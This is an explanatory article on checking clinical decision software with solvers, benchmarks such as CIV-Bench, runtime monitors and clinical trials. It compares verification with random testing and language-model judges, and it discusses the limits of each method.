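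Induction can remove this limit. Suppose the software has not wrongly closed the need so far. If the next contact is a report, the need opens; if it is a delivery, the need closes correctly; any other contact leaves the need unchanged. None of these can wrongly close the need, so the software will never do so, however long the history.

Sometimes a one-step argument is not enough. Suppose the programmers instead keep the old routine but have a nurse ask about food at the second contact in a row without a mention of it, which sets the count back to 0. The count can then never reach 2. But a one-step argument must cover every situation that the model can represent, including an open need with a count of 2, and from there one more contact closes the need. A two-step argument rules that situation out because no event leads to a count of 2. This method is called k-induction. The solver checks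 the first k contacts, then shows that k correct situations in a row are always followed by another correct one.

The same solver can check rules that apply within a single visit. For the gout rule that re-enabled naproxen, it would search for a patient who takes warfarin and is recommended naproxen, and find one with all six conditions. If the programmers then gave the guard the highest priority, the solver would prove that no such patient exists among those the model can describe. To check that missing data never make a patient seem less urgent, the solver compares two copies of the same patient, one with a test result and one without it.

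On a large model, a solver may run out of time before it finds a violation or a proof. The only safe answer is then "unknown", which researchers call an abstention. Verifiers can also have bugs. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reports that its verifier briefly returned "holds" after a timeout. This could have produced a false-safe verdict, but the researchers noticed the bug and corrected it.

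### The CIV-Bench comparison

The same paper, published in June 2026, introduced CIV-Bench, a set of 832 small artificial rule sets and state machines, each with one safety property. The property can fail in 612 of them and holds in the other 220.

The items cover eight areas of care: triage with missing information, medication safety, essential tests, dangerous diagnoses that a clinician must consider, self-harm, unmet social needs, treatment preferences, and maintenance treatment for opioid use disorder. A "stress tier" adds computationally hard items. Some contain one dangerous override among many irrelevant rules, and others require checking whether any combination of physiological values within given ranges leads to a contraindicated recommendation. The stress tier accounts for 84 of the 612 violations.

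The researchers compared an SMT solver, Z3, with random testing and two language-model judges. The random tests used 1,000 inputs or event sequences per item, with every value equally likely. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B, a small model run on the researchers' own hardware. Each judge read the rules and the property once and returned a verdict, with an example of the failure if it found one.

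| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Wrong verdicts | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT verification | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 17 | 30.2 seconds |
| Random testing | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 seconds |

Random testing returned 43 false-safe verdicts: 16 in the stress tier and 27 on realistic items in which a need, preference, treatment or mental-health escalation disappears after a particular sequence of encounters. Qwen3-8B returned 17 wrong verdicts, all in the stress tier, and six of them were false-safe. It missed four other violations, presumably because it gave no usable verdict on them.

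Verification and GPT-5.5 found every violation at every depth. The other two methods did worse on deeper items:

| Depth | Random testing | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 56.5% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 35.7% | 78.6% |

The return to 100% at depth eight looks odd. The paper attributes it to a different mix of items in that group, which is plausible because depth alone does not determine how rare a failure is.

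The published percentages and confidence intervals are consistent with 62 violations at depth six, of which random testing missed 27, and 14 each at depths ten and twelve, of which it missed 16 in total. These missed counts match the 27 realistic violations and 16 stress-tier violations that random testing missed. So it seems that every realistic violation it missed was at depth six, and that the low scores at depths ten and twelve come from the stress tier.

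Three physicians also examined 30 of the items, 20 of which contained violations, using clinical reasoning alone. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm. They found every violation up to depth three, three of four at depth four, and one of four at depth six. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.22. On the same 30 items, verification and the language-model judge each found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18.

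### Objections to the comparison

It would be easy to conclude that hospitals' methods miss deep failures and solvers do not. The benchmark supports a narrower conclusion.

The paper describes the 27 realistic misses as about 5% of 528 longitudinal violations. But the 528 violations come from all eight areas of care and include those that need only one visit. Random testing found all the realistic single-visit violations, so its miss rate on violations that span multiple visits must be higher than 5%.

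The paper also treats 1,000 cases drawn uniformly at random as representative of current quality assurance. Hospital testers usually choose their cases deliberately. Their tests are therefore better than random ones at finding familiar hazards, and probably worse at finding combinations nobody has considered. Random testing found 93% of violations, but this is a poor estimate of the share a hospital's own tests would find.

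Random testing could also have used many more cases. Running 1,000 took about 0.004 seconds per item, so 100,000 would have taken less than half a second, far less time than GPT-5.5 took. That many would almost certainly include the exact five-event sequence from the earlier calculation, which 1,000 cases usually miss. Some of the misses at depth six may therefore be due more to the small number of cases than to a limit of random testing.

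A more serious objection is that the rule sets and state machines in CIV-Bench are small enough to check exhaustively without a solver. To establish the correct verdicts independently, the researchers ran each decision rule set on every possible input and explored every reachable situation of each state machine. Solvers matter for larger sets, such as one with twenty conditions and 1.1 trillion possible patients, and CIV-Bench doesn't show how well verification works at that size.

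The physicians' result is weak evidence about clinicians. One detection in four at depth six is compatible with a true detection rate from about 5% to 70%. Clinicians also normally read charts rather than audit rule logic, and a chart showing a new naproxen prescription for a patient on warfarin may stand out much more than a conflict between two abstract rules.

GPT-5.5's perfect score is the most important result for the paper's main claim. The researchers had predicted that verification would find more violations than the judges, but they report that it found no more than GPT-5.5 did. They had replaced the rule names with neutral labels, so hints in the names cannot explain the score. They argue that the real difference is the kind of evidence each method provides. However good a judge's record is, it does not guarantee that the next verdict will be correct. A stronger model can lower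 the error rate, but it still does not provide a proof.

This reply is right about verdicts of "holds". GPT-5.5 missed none of 612 violations, but by the rule of three it could still miss about one in 200 similar ones. The reply matters less for verdicts of "violated", because every failure GPT-5.5 reported came with an example that the researchers could replay, and once a failure is reproduced, it doesn't matter whether a solver or a language model found it. A hospital could reasonably use a language model to search for faults and a solver to confirm that none remain after the repair.

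The judges also had an easier task than they would in practice, because they were given a clean statement of the rules. The researchers accept that the comparison therefore gives an upper limit on how well filters that check live conversations would perform. They did not test those filters.

### Three published guidelines

To test the method on rules they had not written themselves, the researchers translated parts of three American guidelines into logic. For each, the solver proved that a faithful translation met its safety property. The researchers then introduced a realistic copying error, and the solver found a case in which the faulty version would harm a patient.

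| Guideline | Copying error | Patient found by the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fever in infants aged 8 to 60 days | Omits a blood-cell count from the discharge criteria | A 22-day-old with a high count goes home |
| Severe high blood pressure in pregnancy | Requires both readings to be high instead of either | A patient with one dangerously high reading gets no treatment |
| Clot-dissolving treatment for stroke | Omits the limit on diastolic blood pressure | A patient with a diastolic reading above the limit gets the drug |

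The proof covers all 1,696 combinations of age and test results in the infant guideline. This shows that real guidelines can be put into a form that a solver can check. But the errors are shallow, and a tester who tried one patient for each criterion would also have found them. The exercise doesn't show that hospitals' translations contain deep errors that ordinary testing misses.

### Wrong rules and unfaithful models

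A proof applies to the rule as written. If the food rule counts sending a referral as delivering food, the clinic can get a correct proof that the rule is met while its patients go hungry.

Language models often make mistakes when translating guidelines into such rules. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, had a language model convert 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, into 565 formal rules. An expert compared each rule with the original text and found about a fifth wrong. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could become a rule for everyone because the recommendation itself did not mention diabetes, and a solver cannot detect that a rule is missing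 a condition.

After correcting the rules, Xie and Du used the solver to compare them and found 2,442 pairs that conflict only when a patient has both rules' conditions. For example, one guideline might recommend a drug for kidney disease while another warns against it for patients with low blood pressure. Each guideline is consistent by itself, as the two naproxen rules were. Language models found only 8% to 18% of conflicts when they had to search for them in the guidelines' own prose, among unrelated recommendations. The comparison somewhat favours the solver, because Xie and Du built the test from conflicts that their own system had proposed. Still, it suggests that, despite GPT-5.5's success on CIV-Bench, a judge may do much worse on prose than on clean rules.

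Better rule languages could prevent some specification errors. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) points out that established languages check whether a rule is well formed but not whether it relies on suitable evidence. In the paper's system for interpreting genetic variants, experts state which kinds of evidence a rule may use, and the software rejects any rule that uses other kinds. A clinic could similarly require that rules close a food need only on a report from the patient or the food bank. Bouzinier and colleagues have demonstrated the idea only in genetics.

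Even a correct rule can fail if the model differs from the live system. The Boston alert for patients on amiodarone stopped working when another system changed its code for the drug. A proof of the alert's logic would have remained valid throughout those years, because the logic had not changed. The model of the food need above assumes one record per patient. If the hospital merges duplicate records and keeps only the newer list of needs, an open need can disappear, because the model doesn't include merges.

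### Free text

A solver can check what follows from the statement "this person is at risk of self-harm", but not whether the statement is true. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on determining that. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology agreed on four rules for replies by mental-health chatbots. One requires a crisis contact, such as the American 988 line, whenever the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm. The rules use sixteen facts about the conversation. The solver Z3 proved seven properties of the rules, and a separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

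In use, a language model determines fifteen of the sixteen facts, and a text search checks the last one, which is whether the reply contains 988 or 911. If the model can't determine a fact, the software assumes the more dangerous answer. Lyu and colleagues compared this system with the same language model used as a judge, reading the rules and giving a verdict directly.

The judge model wrongly flagged 55 of 65 replies as lacking a crisis number when all 65 contained one. When prompted separately to check those 55 replies for a crisis contact, the same model correctly found one in 54. The rule-based system cannot make this mistake because it uses a text search to check for the contact. But it raised false crisis alarms on 39 of 81 messages, compared with 23 for the judge. Each missed 2 of the 13 cases that needed a crisis contact, which is too small a sample to show which is safer.

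The solver's proof covers the rules but not the wording of the questions through which the model extracts the facts, and a later revision shows how much that wording affects the system's behaviour. The clinicians clarified some rules, and the team reworded the questions. On 500 borderline but mostly harmless prompts, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%, and the reworded questions accounted for 44 of the 50 additional blocks. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unaltered, and Lyu and colleagues say that the system is not ready for users.

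The system's mistakes are easier to trace because every verdict lists the rule and facts that led to it. If the system blocked a reply because the model misread someone's distress, staff can see which fact to correct.

### Waymark's trials

The CIV-Bench researchers work for Waymark, which provides free medical and social services to people on Medicaid. Waymark has also tried rule checks in live care. *ANCHOR Validation Trial in High-Risk Multidisciplinary Care* describes a system that compares AI recommendations with a library of 3,206 clinical rules. The trial planned to assign 240 patients at random to physicians working alone, physicians with recommendations from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, or physicians with those recommendations and the rule check. Three physicians who did not know which group each patient was in would then look for serious errors, such as a contraindicated drug or a missed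 dangerous diagnosis. According to the trial's record, 240 patients are too few for a definite answer about benefit.

This trial probably had null results. UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)*, a listing for Waymark's next trial, describes an unnamed earlier trial in which a generic set of rules raised roughly 30 or more flags per encounter and produced null results. At ten seconds per flag, reading 30 of them would take five minutes of every visit.

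This null result is only weak evidence against the kind of proof in CIV-Bench, because programmers run those proofs before release and clinicians never see them. But it suggests that thousands of individually sensible rules can be useless when they all become live alerts.

The new system, CITE, compares an AI-written care plan with the patient's facts and a collection of medical evidence. It is meant to raise only flags specific to the patient, such as a conflict between a drug and an allergy, and to support each flag with a quotation. The trial will again enrol 240 people. Its main outcomes are how accurate the flags are, how many are raised per encounter, and how often clinicians accept them. Serious hazards are too rare for a trial of this size to show whether CITE prevents them. None of the listed hazards concerns an unmet social need.

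Waymark's *CITE* (2026) gives the trial's planned dates as September 2026 to September 2027. DataLookout's *Waymark Clinical Trial Pipeline* (2026) listed the trial as not yet recruiting on 16 August 2026, which is the latest dated status. UCSF's undated listing also shows it as not yet accepting patients.

### Model checking of sepsis treatment

Some clinical AI has no written rules for a solver to check. Reinforcement learning, for example, produces a policy that chooses a treatment for each patient state. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked such a policy with probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an outcome is instead of whether it can happen.

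The model has 717 states, derived from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients with sepsis. In each state, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The tool, COOL-MC, can then calculate the best and worst results that any policy could achieve:

| Question | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible chance of survival | Pmax(◇ survived) | 87.5% |
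| Lowest possible chance of survival | Pmin(◇ survived) | 63.3% |
| Highest possible chance of survival without severe organ failure on the way | Pmax(¬severe U survived) | 46.7% |

◇ means "eventually", ¬ means "not", and U means "until". The third formula depends on the whole course of treatment, so two policies with equal survival could score differently on it.

The trained policy reached the maximum survival figure of 87.5%, as expected, because it had first learned to imitate a policy that the model checker had calculated to be optimal. However, an analysis of its inputs showed that in 93.4% of states, the most important one was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore have learned mainly to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The survival figure alone does not reveal this possibility,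 which could be dangerous in patients unlike those in the model.

All these probabilities are exact for the model, but the model is based on treatment between 2001 and 2012. Gross emphasises that it is unsuitable for guiding medical practice. COOL-MC also handles only policies that depend on the patient's current state, not on earlier history. To check whether a recommender like the one for Medicaid patients keeps postponing food assistance, someone would have to add the relevant history to each state. Adding ten yes-or-no facts about past visits would increase the number of states from 717 to more than 730,000.

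### Monitors that follow obligations

A runtime monitor avoids the problem of an unfaithful model by checking events in the live record as they happen. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, recommends such monitors as a complement where nobody can prove a whole system safe, as with software that contains a language model. The monitor doesn't need the software's reason for closing a need. It only applies a rule such as "The software may close a patient's food need only if a delivery to that patient has occurred since the latest report of need." In the second of the two logs described earlier, it would raise an alarm at row 4, when the software closed B's need. A nurse could then reopen the need the next morning, long before anyone relied on the empty list.

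Rules with deadlines need more care, because an obligation that is unmet before its deadline is neither a success nor a violation. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) gives each obligation a start time and a deadline. In one of its examples, a physician must sign a patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours of the end of the hospital stay. The air traffic monitor described above has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for obligations that someone can still meet. If a clinic must contact a patient within 30 days and has not yet done so, its monitor should show "pending" on day 12 and "violated" on day 31.

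Rules also change while obligations are pending. Suppose a clinic shortens that deadline to 14 days when a patient has already waited 20. If the new rule applies to this patient, the clinic is immediately late, although staff had ten days left under the old one. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) judges each pending obligation by the deadline that applied when it began. In a case study with 30,000 clinical-alarm obligations, running the old and new rules side by side took about three times as long as running one. It still took less than a microsecond per event, so computing time should not stop a clinic from monitoring every open need.

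Monitors can also distinguish an attempt from a result. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes a monitor for robots in hospitals. After a patient's pill dispenser opens, the monitor checks for a measurable effect on the body within a set time. An equivalent rule for social care would require a food delivery within two weeks of a referral.

A monitor still depends on what people record, so if a nurse enters a delivery that never arrived, the monitor counts it as made. *SoK* also notes that the simplest temporal logics cannot express rates, such as a limit on the share of false alarms in a month, so a monitor needs a more expressive language to check them.

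The closest examples in large-scale use come from the US Veterans Health Administration, where "e-triggers" search records for abnormal test results without timely follow-up. *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* reports on 11 sites, where triggers flagged 1,286 of 5,130 abnormal results related to colorectal cancer (25%) and 2,436 of 7,314 related to lung cancer (33%). *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* applied triggers to 14 years of records and found higher average rates, including 55.5% for abnormal stool tests and 45.4% for lung imaging. Some flagged patients may have had follow-up elsewhere, but the rates are high enough that health systems should address them.

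Finding a neglected result helps only if someone acts on it. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials in which triggers led to faster follow-up. In one, staff first emailed the responsible clinician, then phoned, and finally told the clinical director. Some clinicians did not respond, which weakened the effect, so the reviewers concluded that such systems need a back-up. For social needs, the back-up could be a care manager with the authority and time to call the patient.

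### Audits and trials with long follow-up

Neither a proof nor a monitor can establish that patients are better off, because a clinic can follow every rule and still refer patients to an empty food bank. To find out, someone has to track the same patients over months and ask them.

A cheaper method than formal verification is for the clinic to audit whole patient histories and phone the patients to check that the record describes their needs correctly. This can find losses of information that nobody has written a rule for, such as a later summary that records a patient's refusal as consent, but only after they have happened.

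A randomised trial could show whether a monitor or a verified rule set changes what happens to patients, if it lasts long enough. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues measured treatment failure within 14 days, which is reasonable for acute illness but too short for a need that disappears at the fourth visit. A trial of social needs would probably have to run for a year. Suppose 20% of recorded needs are still unmet after a year of ordinary care, and a monitor reduces this to 15%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 900 patients per group, compared with 80 per group in Waymark's trials.
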